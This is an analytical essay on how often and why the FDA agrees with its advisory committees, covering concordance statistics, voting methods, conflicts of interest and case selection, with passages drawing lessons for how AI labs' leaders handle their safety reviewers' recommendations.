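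Overall agreement and kappa barely move because two large changes cancel out. Over time, the FDA approves more drugs, both those the committee supported and those it opposed. Each late approval turns a disagreement into an agreement if the committee voted yes, and an agreement into a disagreement if it voted no. After one year, the typical disagreement is a drug that the committee supported and the FDA has not approved, but by 2022 it is a drug that the committee opposed and the FDA approved. A reader could therefore conclude from the first column that the FDA is stricter than its advisers, and from the second that it is more lenient, even though the two columns cover almost the same votes.

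A one-year limit affects the two groups differently because approval takes much longer after a negative vote (a median of 700 days) than after a positive one (74 days). A quarter of the approvals that followed a negative vote came more than four years after it. For 2001 to 2010, Ma and colleagues similarly found a median of 140 days when at least two thirds of the members had voted for approval and 699 days when a third or fewer had. The 699-day figure deserves little weight because it describes at most two drugs, the only ones in their sample approved without a majority.

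Many late approvals do not override the committee's advice. A no vote often means that the company has not yet shown enough evidence, so the FDA does not contradict its advisers if it approves the drug after another trial succeeds. Sometimes the committee explicitly advises waiting. One committee voted that the FDA should defer a decision on pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, for a type of breast cancer until the results of a further trial arrived. The FDA waited for the results and then approved that use. Comparing only the direction of the vote with the final outcome would count this as an override, even though the FDA followed the advice.

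The FDA also approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, that committees had wanted to delay. These are much clearer overrides because the FDA did not wait for the trials to finish, but the FDA and the committees may not have judged the same evidence. According to MedCity News, the committee voted 8–5 to delay selinexor, and the FDA approved it partly on confidential early data from the unfinished trial.

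The FDA could have settled the matter in such cases by asking the committee to vote again, but it usually did not. Including the votes that Daval and colleagues excluded, the FDA approved 26 new drugs after a committee had first voted no, and it held a second committee vote on only six of them. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers therefore had no chance to assess the new data on the other drugs. Forrest and colleagues interpret this as the FDA protecting its reputation by avoiding outside scrutiny before a controversial reversal. The counts are consistent with that, but officials might also have thought the new evidence was clear enough without a meeting.

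A short window, however, miscounts delays as refusals. Of the 48 new products in Zhang's data that a committee supported and the FDA had not approved within a year, 29 later won approval. Some of those delays may have been unrelated to the question the committee considered. For example, the FDA can hold up a drug because of a problem at the factory while accepting the committee's view that the drug works. No single cut-off date can separate these cases from real disagreements. That requires knowing why the FDA made its first decision and what new evidence it had when it made the last one.

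### Is the FDA stricter than its advisers?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the FDA tended to be more conservative than its committees. Of the 83 decisions in their data that went against a committee, 75 per cent were stricter than the advice and 25 per cent less strict. But about 71 per cent of the committee votes in this sample were favourable, so the FDA had more favourable votes to override. If it had overridden favourable and unfavourable votes at the same rate, about 71 per cent of its disagreements would have been stricter than the advice. The actual rates were close, at 23 per cent for favourable votes and 19 per cent for unfavourable ones, so most of the apparent strictness comes from the mix of votes.

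The two rates are close partly because each combines different kinds of decision. Zhang and colleagues counted both votes against approving a new product and votes to restrict one already on sale as unfavourable. In 12 of the 21 less strict decisions in Brennan's breakdown, the FDA had not adopted a committee's recommended safety measure within a year. The other nine were approvals of new products or uses that the committee had opposed. By contrast, the FDA declined to approve 61 new products or uses that a committee had supported.

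These accounts do not give separate override rates for approvals, but the published totals limit them to a narrow range. In the first year, the FDA turned down roughly 24 per cent of the new products and uses that its committees supported, and it approved roughly 10 per cent of those they opposed. So it seems to have been stricter than its advisers on approvals between 2008 and 2015, though it was more lenient on safety measures. In both cases the FDA was slower than its committees to make a change, whether by letting a product onto the market or by restricting one already there, but the two kinds of delay affect patients very differently.

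The other studies provide little evidence that the FDA is generally stricter than its committees. In Daval's one-year figures, the FDA failed to approve 15 per cent of the new drugs with a positive vote and approved 12 per cent of those with a negative one. In Ma's figures, the rates were 12 and 14 per cent. Tapley and colleagues also found that the FDA was no more likely to override a favourable vote than an unfavourable one. All three studies covered only drugs, so the FDA's handling of medical devices may explain part of Zhang's result.

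The same arithmetic applies to AI labs. If a lab's reviewers recommend releasing nearly every model, then in almost every disagreement, executives will be holding back a model the reviewers had passed, perhaps for commercial reasons. Executives could then appear more cautious than their safety staff even if they ignored every warning the staff gave. To avoid this mistake, an outsider would need to know how often executives override each kind of recommendation, rather than the share of overrides in each direction.

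### The unusual years of 2025 and 2026

The FDA seemed to follow its advisers less often in 2025. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that it had gone against them in three of seven cases, compared with 16 per cent of cases between 2020 and 2024 (BioSpace, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). The FDA approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one.

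The FDA's 57 per cent agreement rate in 2025 gives some reason to suspect that it had become more likely to disagree with its committees, but seven votes are too few to show this. If its true rate of disagreement had stayed at 16 per cent, it would still disagree three or more times in about 9 per cent of years with seven votes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2025 agreement rate runs from about 18 to 90 per cent. The agency was also holding far fewer meetings than before, and it may have chosen different kinds of cases for them.

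There is apparently no published rate for 2026, only individual cases. On 4 September, the FDA granted accelerated approval to AstraZeneca's camizestrant, a breast cancer treatment (FDA, 2026). An advisory panel had earlier rejected the drug, according to the Free Press Journal's *AstraZeneca’s Breast Cancer Drug Etcamah Gets US FDA Approval*. For two other products, reviewed in late July, the FDA's decisions matched the committees' votes, one a yes and the other a no. These three cases are not the full record for the year. For instance, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (Alvarado, 2026) describes another vote in June. A rate calculated from the cases that made the news would be misleading, because reporters pay more attention to surprising decisions.

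### What the agreement rate can say about influence

Daval and colleagues also measured how quickly approvals followed the votes. The hazard ratio for approval after a positive vote was 9.42 (95 per cent confidence interval 5.99 to 14.80). Among drugs still awaiting approval at any given time, the FDA was approving those with a positive vote at about nine times the rate of those with a negative one. An association this strong is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a company or investor could reasonably use the vote to forecast the decision.

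The ratio does not measure influence, because Daval and colleagues do not report adjusting for the strength of the evidence, and shared evidence alone can produce agreement this close. If about two thirds of drugs deserve approval, and a committee and the FDA each independently reach the correct verdict 93 per cent of the time, they will agree on 87 per cent of drugs, with a kappa of about 0.71. Both figures are close to the real ones, although the committee in this example has no influence.

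Ma and colleagues treated the votes as a diagnostic test for approval. Committees had endorsed 43 of the 45 drugs in the sample that the FDA approved, and 6 of the 18 that it did not. Ma and colleagues suggested that drug companies set up similar panels to help decide which products to invest in. If a private panel could predict the FDA's decisions as well as a public one does, it would do so without influencing the agency, which might never learn the panel's conclusions.

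The record does limit how many verdicts the votes could have changed. If a vote never pushes the FDA in the opposite direction, it can have changed the yes-or-no verdict only where the FDA ended up doing what the committee recommended. For new drugs after one year, the votes therefore changed between zero and 86 per cent of verdicts. The disagreements also show that whatever control the FDA has over its committees does not guarantee the answer it wants.

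The FDA had already rejected both products before the two meetings in late July 2026, so they come unusually close to showing which way the agency was leaning before it heard the advice.

The first was deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart muscle disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had rejected it in July 2025 for lack of substantial evidence that it worked, and Capricor returned with a new trial. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) describes how FDA staff objected that the company had changed its main measure and its statistical methods after the last patient visit. The committee voted 9–3 that the trial did not provide substantial evidence for the heart condition. Capricor then submitted two years of follow-up data and asked for approval based on arm function instead, and the FDA postponed its deadline by three months, according to *FDA extends Capricor's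 Deramiocel PDUFA target date to Nov 22, 2026* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of a company filing. The FDA rejected the therapy again in November (Griffith, 2026, *Capricor Shares Sink 74% After FDA Rejects Duchenne Cell Therapy*). A concordance study would probably record a match, even though the committee had voted on a different use from the one Capricor was seeking by the end. There is also no sign that the vote changed the outcome, since the FDA had rejected the therapy before the meeting and its staff were still unconvinced at the meeting.

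The second product was RP1, Replimune's engineered virus for advanced melanoma, which the FDA had rejected twice. FDA scientists still had concerns when the committee met, Gardner (2026) reported in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*. The committee voted 10–3 that the trial's efficacy results "are evaluable and clinically meaningful", according to Carey in *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*. It did not vote directly on approval. A week later, on 6 August, the FDA gave the treatment accelerated approval, which depends on the success of a further trial.

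In a tally of votes and decisions, RP1 and deramiocel each count as one match, but they are very different as evidence of influence because the FDA reversed itself on RP1 after the vote and kept its existing position on deramiocel. *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026) credits the advisers, along with physicians and patients, with persuading the agency to reconsider. The speed of the approval leaves some doubt about how much the vote contributed. The FDA usually takes more than two months to approve a drug after a positive vote, so senior officials may have been preparing to approve RP1 before the committee met, and may have wanted the committee's support for a reversal they had already chosen.

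## What predicts disagreement between the FDA and its advisers

Zhang and colleagues' *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) found that disagreement between the FDA and its advisers was associated with how divided the committee was and with whether the vote concerned a safety measure rather than a new product or use. News coverage, members' conflicts of interest and the views of public speakers showed no significant association.

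### The regression

Zhang and colleagues used multivariable logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several characteristics at once. Their outcome was whether the FDA's action within a year differed from the committee's recommendation. A model of this kind has the form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

Here p is the probability of disagreement, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. Each x is a characteristic of the meeting, and its b measures how strongly it is associated with disagreement when the other characteristics stay the same. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds when x rises by one unit.

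The FDA disagreed with 22 per cent of votes in this sample, so the overall odds of disagreement were 0.22 ÷ 0.78, or 0.28. An odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 0.56, which is a probability of 36 per cent, less than double the original 22 per cent. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.

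Zhang and colleagues measured consensus as the share of members who voted with the majority. According to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but* (2019), they measured news coverage by counting articles in the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal in the six months before the meeting. Unmet medical need, which they measured using special regulatory programmes and orphan status (a designation for treatments of rare diseases), did not predict disagreement either.

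The more lopsided the advisers' vote, the more often the FDA followed it, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). Joseph Ross, a co-author of the paper, told MedCity News that consensus was "the only variable that came up" (*FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided*, 2019), but the paper's abstract also names the type of action as a predictor.

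In the published counts, the FDA went against 13 of 27 votes on safety measures (48 per cent) and 70 of 349 votes on new products and uses (20 per cent). The odds ratio is (13 ÷ 14) ÷ (70 ÷ 279), or 3.7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.7 to 8.2. Unlike the regression, this rough estimate does not adjust for consensus or anything else. The interval is wide because there were so few safety votes, but even its lower end is well above 1.

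Zhang suggested to BioWorld that the FDA may hold back from new safety measures to preserve its credibility, a motive that can't be tested with the counts. The one-year limit may also explain part of the difference, since a warning that took the FDA and a company 13 months to agree on would count as a disagreement.

### Why the FDA follows lopsided votes more often

Officials may find a 12–0 vote more persuasive than a 7–5 vote, or harder to defy in public. But the FDA would agree more often with united committees even if it ignored every vote, because committees tend to be united when the evidence is clear, and the FDA sees the same evidence.

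A close vote also depends heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose 55 per cent of qualified experts would support a drug, and the FDA picks 13 of them at random. A majority of the panel would oppose the drug about 36 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of experts supported it, that would happen about once in 10,000 panels. An agency that ignored its panels and always sided with most experts in the field would therefore disagree with many closely divided panels and almost no united ones.

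The vote margin is therefore a good predictor of disagreement but a poor measure of influence. An even split gives no forecast. In January 2019, for example, a committee split 8–8 on sotagliflozin, a diabetes drug, and the FDA rejected it two months later. Researchers must either drop such cases or choose a rule for counting them.

### Temporary and permanent members

The FDA often adds temporary voting members to a committee for a particular meeting, and it could choose people likely to agree with it. Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether temporary members' votes match the agency's decisions more closely than those of permanent members, who usually serve for several years. For each of their 88 drug cases from 2017 to 2021, they compared each group's majority with the FDA's later action. Temporary members made up half of the voters (658 of 1,315).

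The FDA's action matched the temporary members' majority in 77 cases (87.5 per cent) and the permanent members' majority in 71 (80.7 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 1.08 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.95 to 1.23), so chance could easily explain the gap. The FDA adds temporary members for their expertise in the product or disease, and that expertise might lead them to the same conclusion as the agency's staff, so even a real gap would not show that the FDA had picked people likely to agree with it.

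Chaudhry and colleagues reported one statistically significant difference. When the majority of temporary members disagreed with the FDA's eventual decision, they had favoured putting the drug on the market or keeping it there in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for permanent members (p = 0.03). This finding deserves little weight, because a standard test on those two fractions (Fisher's exact test) gives a p-value of about 0.25, and the paper's breakdown of the cases adds up to nine for permanent members rather than ten.

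Their table is more useful as a check on Zhang's result about consensus, although they did not use it for that purpose. In 70 of the 88 cases, the temporary and permanent members either both matched the FDA's decision or both failed to. In the other 18, only one group matched it, so the two halves of the committee had not given the same answer. Combining these counts with the 13 disagreements for whole committees gives the following rates:

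| How the two groups voted | Cases | FDA went against the whole committee |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 70 | 5 (7%) |
| Different answers, or one group tied | 18 | 8 (44%) |

Three of the eight were tied votes. Without them, the rate for divided committees falls to 5 of 15, or 33 per cent, still far above 7 per cent. The numbers are small, but they come from later years than most of Zhang's votes and show the same pattern.

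The study covered only drugs. Chaudhry and colleagues could not account for people who sat on several committees, differences in expertise, or members influencing one another. Such influence matters for any measure of consensus, because 12 people who follow a confident colleague produce the same tally as 12 who reach the same conclusion independently.

### The switch to simultaneous voting

Until the summer of 2007, members of the FDA's drug committees voted aloud in turn, so the last person to vote knew how everyone else had voted. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that critics already suspected the committees of being too accommodating to drug companies, and that very high rates of unanimity strengthened this suspicion. Of the 38 votes Urfalino and Costa collected, 17 were unanimous.

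The FDA's advisers have voted simultaneously since 30 July 2007, at first by raising their hands and later by machine. The agency said it was concerned about "momentum", the risk that some members would follow the votes before theirs, perhaps without realising it. It rejected secret ballots because, as it wrote in its guidance on voting, each opinion "should be clearly understood and identified with that expert".

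The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from around 45 per cent under the old method, in which members voted in turn, to 26 per cent under the new one. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change in method to estimate how much members had been copying one another. In its model, about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and panellists did so in 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn. On a panel of 12, that is about one vote per question, which is enough to turn an 11–1 vote into a unanimous one.

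Some of the fall in unanimity may have had other causes. Urfalino and Costa note that the FDA also tightened its limits on members' financial ties around the same time, so the people voting may have changed along with the method.

Medical device panels do not show the same pattern. An analysis posted by FDA Law Blog (2018) compared 37 device panels held before the change with 52 after it and found that votes did not become more evenly split. The average share of yes votes rose from 71 to 80 per cent, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.14). The reform may therefore not have had the same effect everywhere, although the two results do not directly contradict each other, because one measures the average share of yes votes and the other measures the rate of unanimity.

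Simultaneous voting also doesn't stop members from influencing one another during the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* covers split votes on one device panel from 1997 to 2005, some taken in turn and some simultaneously. Under both methods, members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were more often in the minority. If members were simply copying one another, later speakers would be in the minority less often, because they would have the most votes or opinions to copy. Still, the result suggests that votes depend partly on the order of discussion, even when members can't see how others are voting.

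All the votes Zhang studied were held in 2008 or later, under the new system, so their margins are a better guide to what members privately thought. Margins from earlier votes, such as those from 2001–2004 that Tapley and colleagues counted, probably overstate how much the advisers agreed.

### What the null results mean

Zhang and colleagues found no significant association between disagreement and media coverage, conflicts of interest or public speakers, but this does not show that these factors have no effect. The study included 376 votes and only 83 disagreements, and the precision of its estimates depends largely on the number of disagreements.

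Half of the meetings might share a characteristic, such as above-average news coverage. If the FDA disagreed with 28 per cent of the votes that had above-average coverage and 16 per cent of the others, a study with 83 disagreements would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 26 and 18 per cent, the chance would be about one in two. A characteristic shared by only a tenth of the meetings would have to triple the odds of disagreement for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting its effect. Overlap between the variables makes the estimates even less precise. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs at least ten disagreements for each variable, so Zhang and colleagues could include about eight.

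A further problem is that most public speakers take the same side. In a study of recent meetings, testimony overwhelmingly favoured approval and nearly half of the speakers reported some conflict of interest, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025). If the same was true between 2008 and 2015, Zhang and colleagues had few meetings with hostile speakers to compare with the rest. They also warned that their data might not capture recent growth in the number of speakers and in sponsorship.

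Pressure from supporters could also change many decisions without changing the overall rate of disagreement. Suppose committees support 73 of every 100 products, roughly the share in Zhang's data. The FDA normally rejects 24 per cent of those and approves 10 per cent of the other 27, which makes about 20 disagreements. Now suppose vocal patients persuade the agency to reject only 20 per cent of the products with a positive vote and to approve 20 per cent of those with a negative one. The chance of approval after a negative vote has doubled, but there are still about 20 disagreements. A model that combines both kinds of disagreement into one outcome would therefore show almost no effect from the pressure.

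Outside pressure may also affect how quickly the FDA decides. Carpenter (2002), a study reviewed by Forrest and colleagues, found that media coverage and wealthier patient groups were associated with shorter FDA review times between 1977 and 2000. Forrest and colleagues caution that a finding about speed may not apply to the decision itself. The two results are compatible, since the FDA could review a popular drug faster without approving anything it would otherwise have rejected.

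McCormack (2018), also in that review, looked up the FDA's reasons for disagreeing with drug committee votes from 2010 to 2015. The reasons mostly concerned the clinical evidence, while 24 per cent were unknown. That fits with a limited role for outside pressure, though an agency that had given in to pressure would be unlikely to say so.

### Financial conflicts of interest

A committee member's financial ties could affect that member's vote, the committee's majority or the FDA's final decision. Zhang's null result concerns only whether the majority and the decision matched. If members with ties to a company gave a committee a majority for approval and the FDA then approved the product, the case would count as agreement.

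Few members with serious conflicts now vote, which makes any effect of those conflicts hard to detect. A 2007 law limited how many could take part, and their participation stayed low after Congress lifted the cap in 2012, BioWorld reported. GAO audited one FDA committee's meetings and found that the FDA had excluded a member because of a conflict 15 times and granted a waiver once. The FDA also let members take part seven times despite concerns about how their ties might look.

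Studies of individual advisers' votes give mixed results on the effect of financial ties, depending on which ties the researchers count. Pham-Kanter, in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval tended to vote in its favour, but members who also had ties to its competitors did not. Cooper and Golec, in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. They found stronger evidence that a member's expertise drives the vote. The most sought-after experts are also likely to have the most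 industry ties, so in a simple comparison an effect of expertise can look like an effect of money.

Conflicts of interest can occasionally decide a panel's verdict. The FDA's cancer drug committee once reviewed six uses of three immunotherapies that the agency had approved on early evidence. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep the approvals more than three quarters of the time, and the other members did so two thirds of the time, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*. Without the votes of the members with waivers, one of the six outcomes would have been different.

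There is less evidence that members' conflicts of interest affect final decisions. Tibau and colleagues (2016) examined 82 meetings of the same cancer committee from 2000 to 2014 and found no statistically significant link between members' conflicts and either the committee's votes or the FDA's approvals. With 82 meetings, the study could have detected only a large effect.

### Selinexor

The cancer drug committee voted 8–5 to delay selinexor, Karyopharm's treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, but the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in July 2019 without waiting. The case shows both the value and the limits of using the vote margin to predict disagreement.

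The majority had eight votes, or 62 per cent. If two of those members had voted the other way, the committee would have advised against waiting, and the FDA's decision would have counted as agreement. Specialists outside the panel were also unhappy with the approval. Brennan reported that Vincent Rajkumar of the Mayo Clinic called it one of two FDA decisions on myeloma drugs that he disagreed with. Vinay Prasad, then at Oregon Health and Science University, pointed out that 8.9 per cent of patients in the trial had fatal side effects attributed to the drug.

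Based on Zhang's data, which cover the eight years ending in 2015, the FDA was relatively likely to go against this vote. Approval still would not have been the obvious forecast, because the FDA approved only eight new products in that period that a committee had opposed. The vote margin also could not reflect the confidential early trial results that the agency had seen. Officials may have approved selinexor because they knew more than the committee, rather than because five of its members had been willing to go ahead.

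Even the direction of the vote is open to interpretation. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* lists selinexor among drugs the FDA approved after a negative vote. Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* refers only to the "possibility" that the agency had acted against its advisers. A table of yes and no votes counts a vote to wait the same as a vote to reject, although a member who votes to wait may expect the drug to work and one who votes to reject it probably does not.

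### Predictions for AI labs

Nobody has tested whether these patterns hold at AI labs, which do not publish how individual reviewers voted. The FDA record suggests some predictions that an outsider could test with the right data.

Lab leaders will probably override their safety reviewers more often when the reviewers are split. That would not prove that united reviewers are more persuasive, because reviewers and leaders may simply agree on the easy cases. It would be more revealing if leaders overrode united reviewers as often as divided ones, because considerations outside the review, such as a competitor's launch, would then probably be driving their decisions.

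A fair test would need each reviewer's opinion before the group discusses it. If members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group hear the chair's opinion first, they may go along with it, as some FDA panellists did with earlier votes when they voted in turn. So a lab that collects written opinions separately before each meeting should record more dissent than one that notes only the group's conclusion, even if its reviewers disagree no more often.

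The override rate should also differ by type of decision. The FDA went against its committees more than twice as often on safety measures as on new products and uses. If labs behave similarly, their leaders will reject proposed restrictions on a model already in use more often than conditions on a new launch. Commercial pressure could make the gap wider at a lab than at the FDA, because such restrictions would take away something the lab's customers pay for.

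The direction of overrides is harder to predict for new launches. When the FDA puts off a decision on a new drug, the drug stays off the market. If a lab has already set a launch date and puts off a decision on its reviewers' objections, the model may go out on schedule. The same reluctance to change course could therefore make the FDA stricter than its advisers but make a lab's leaders more lenient than their reviewers.

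Outsiders should learn little from a lab that reports only unanimous verdicts. The vote margin would be the same for every model, so it could not help predict which recommendations the lab's leaders would reject. Readers could not distinguish a model that worried no reviewers from one that half of them opposed until the final meeting. When FDA committee members vote simultaneously, only about a quarter of the questions put to them end in a unanimous vote, although the agency tends to send them its harder cases. If a lab reported complete agreement on a long series of difficult releases, the way it recorded its reviewers' opinions would be a more likely explanation than real agreement. Outsiders would learn more from a count of dissenters.

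## Which products get reviewed, and who sets the question and the standard

Leaders can shape the result of a safety review before it starts by choosing which products go to the reviewers, what to ask about them, and what standard the products must meet. The FDA makes the first two choices for its advisory committees, while Congress sets the basic standard for approving a drug. AI labs make all three choices for their own models.

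### How the choice of cases changes the agreement rate

Suppose a drug agency receives 100 applications a year. The evidence is clear in 80 of them, and the other 20 are hard. The agency and its advisers would reach the same verdict on 78 of the clear cases and 14 of the hard ones. The advice changes the agency's decision in five of the hard cases and none of the clear ones.

| Applications the agency refers | Agreement | Decisions the advice changes |
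|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 92 of 100 (92%) | 5 |
| Only the 20 hard ones | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 |
| Only the 80 clear ones | 78 of 80 (98%) | 0 |

The advisers and officials are the same people in every row, and they agree most often when the advice changes nothing. If an agency stopped referring its hard cases, its agreement rate would rise from 92 to 98 per cent, but it would lose all the benefit of the advice.

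In this example, the agreement rate is 0.70h + 0.975(1 − h), where h is the share of referred cases that are hard. Raising h from 35 to 71 per cent would lower agreement from 88 to 78 per cent, a drop as large as the gap between the rates that Daval's and Zhang's teams found for the FDA.

### The decline in FDA committee meetings

The FDA now refers far fewer drugs to its drug advisory committees than it used to. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of these committees in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021, and meetings without a vote on any regulatory action fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021.

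*Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) also reports that 55 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee first, compared with 59 per cent in 2011 and 6 per cent (three drugs) in 2021. These percentages leave out drugs that the FDA never approved, including any that it rejected on a committee's advice.

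The pandemic probably explains little of this decline. Committees reviewed 16 of the 45 new drugs approved in 2015 but only four of the 46 approved in 2017, three years before Covid-19. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have become more selective, wanted to avoid the cost of preparing for meetings, or come to rely more on its own staff and on industry experts. Forrest and colleagues suggest that the agency may have been deliberately limiting outside scrutiny. The counts are consistent with all of these explanations.

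Meetings became even rarer in 2025. The FDA held 38 meetings of all its advisory committees in 2024 but 11 between January and 6 November 2025, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Jefferies, using a narrower count, found seven meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, BioSpace reported.

The FDA says little about how it chooses which products to send to an advisory committee. Since 1979, its regulations have listed high-priority categories, such as drugs with a narrow margin between benefit and risk or drugs that cause major scientific controversy, but the FDA does not have to follow the list. It must give reasons when it approves a new drug without a committee meeting, but Daval and Kesselheim found that it often gives them in a single sentence. In January 2023, for example, the FDA granted accelerated approval to lecanemab, a disputed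 Alzheimer's drug, without consulting a committee. It explained that the drug raised no new or unexpected safety or efficacy issues for its class. After public criticism, it took lecanemab to a committee that June, before deciding on full approval.

Agreement between the FDA and its committees showed no clear trend as the meetings became less frequent. Agreement should have fallen if the FDA had mainly stopped referring easy cases, and risen if it had mainly stopped referring hard ones. The FDA may have cut both kinds in similar proportions, but there are too few votes each year to tell. With 18 votes in a year, a single decision changes the agreement rate by almost six percentage points. Because there were fewer meetings, the committees' advice could affect far fewer decisions in 2021 than in 2012, even if it remained just as persuasive in each case.

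The FDA also chooses whether to ask a committee about the same drug twice, and this choice has a large effect on the agreement rate even when the same drugs reach the market. Of the 26 new drugs the FDA approved after a first negative vote, it took only six back for a second vote. All six received a yes, so they count as agreements in the 88 per cent rate for new drugs up to November 2022. If the FDA had approved those six without asking again, the rate would have been 85 per cent (176 of 207). If it had taken all 26 back and received a yes each time, the rate would have been 98 per cent (202 of 207).

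### Modelling the decision to consult

A study of committee votes can partly correct for this selection by also examining which products the agency refers. Lavertu and Weimer (2011) tried this in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, using data on drugs and medical devices from 1997 to 2006. They modelled whether the FDA consulted a committee, whether it approved the product, and how long approval took. Their explanatory variables included whether a drug had a new active ingredient, whether it qualified for faster review, how much media attention its disease received, and how active interest groups were.

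According to the summary by Forrest and colleagues, the FDA was more likely to consult a committee when a product was new, when the political stakes were high, or when the agency's staff were short of capacity. Approval was more likely and came faster when more members voted yes. Consulting a committee did not lengthen drug reviews overall, which suggests the FDA need not avoid meetings to save time. The president's party did not affect how the agency treated the advice.

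Zhang and colleagues' null finding on media coverage applies only to products that had reached a vote. If public attention affects which products get a vote, as Lavertu and Weimer found, it could influence the FDA's use of advice in ways that the disagreements don't show.

Their correction for selection is incomplete because they could study the decision to consult a committee only for products that the FDA later approved. The agency may reject many weak applications without a meeting but call committees for weak applications that have vocal supporters. Data on approved products alone would not reveal that pattern. The same gap would exist at an AI lab if outsiders knew which released models had gone through a full review but nothing about the models the lab had abandoned.

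### How the question shapes the vote

The FDA writes the questions its committees vote on, and a small change in wording can reverse the result. In February 1998, a panel considered an antibiotic called Synercid for infections with a type of vancomycin-resistant bacteria. Members voted 7–3 that the company had not shown that the drug was safe and effective for this use. But when asked whether they recommended approval for the same use, they voted 9–1 in favour. *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees* (Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie, 2017) describes the case and notes that the two questions produced the same result for each of the drug's other three proposed uses. A researcher would count an approval for resistant infections as an override if they recorded the first vote, but as agreement if they recorded the second.

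The FDA rarely asks its advisory committees directly whether it should approve a product. Gulfo and colleagues found such a question at only 20 per cent of 144 drug meetings between January 2011 and August 2016. Practice varied widely, from the heart and kidney drug committee, which voted on a direct question at every meeting, to the cancer drug committee, which did so at one of 25. Daval and Kesselheim report that 80 per cent of meetings included a vote on the regulatory question. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions, because Daval and Kesselheim also counted questions about whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, many of which Gulfo and colleagues classed as indirect or as not about approval.

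In May 2010, the FDA stopped asking its medical device panels whether a device should be approved. Panels had previously chosen between approval, approval with conditions, and rejection. Since then, they have voted separately on safety, effectiveness, and the balance of benefit and risk. The agency said that panels' discussions had not always matched their final votes, and that members should address science rather than regulatory issues they might not know well. Gulfo and colleagues were unconvinced because panels had already been discussing the science at length.

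What a committee's vote shows depends on the answers available to its members. In 2014, the FDA asked its cancer drug committee whether the results for olaparib supported accelerated approval or whether consideration of approval should "be delayed" until a further trial reported. Members voted 11–2 to delay. They had no option to reject the drug outright, so the 11 could have included both members who expected the trial to succeed and members who expected it to fail. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group likewise has no option to recommend outright against release.

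The wording of the question matters, as one member's vote on the myeloma drug selinexor shows. The committee voted 8–5 to delay the drug, and Alice Shaw of Massachusetts General Hospital voted with the majority. She said she saw "a probable benefit" for some patients but could not be certain that it outweighed the side effects, according to OncLive's *FDA Panel Votes Against Accelerated Approval of Selinexor for Myeloma*. She would probably have voted yes if the FDA had asked whether the drug helped some patients, and no if it had asked whether the benefits clearly outweighed the risks.

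The FDA also approved a different use from the one the committee had considered. Karyopharm had applied to treat patients who had already received at least three treatments. After the vote, it submitted some results from the unfinished trial, and the FDA responded by approving a narrower use, according to Pink Sheet's *Karyopharm Selinexor Approval Likely Awaits BOSTON Trial*. That use was limited to patients who had received at least four treatments and whose cancer resisted more of the standard drugs (FDA, 2019). The FDA did approve the drug before the trial had finished, but the committee never voted on the narrower use or the new data.

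Most members of the FDA's cancer drug committee seem comfortable with the questions they get. For *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read 990 explanations that members gave for their votes between 2008 and 2022. Members expressed difficulty deciding in only 92 of them (9.3 per cent), and blamed the question's wording in only seven of those. In one of the seven, the member thought the drug "should be approved" but struggled with being asked whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

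Members had difficulty with about 4 per cent of votes on whether the FDA should approve a drug. The rate was about 5 percentage points higher for questions about benefit and risk, 11 points higher for whether a randomised trial was needed, and 15 points higher for whether to withdraw an approved use. The FDA may ask those questions about harder cases, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Members may also answer a badly framed question without noticing its effect on them.

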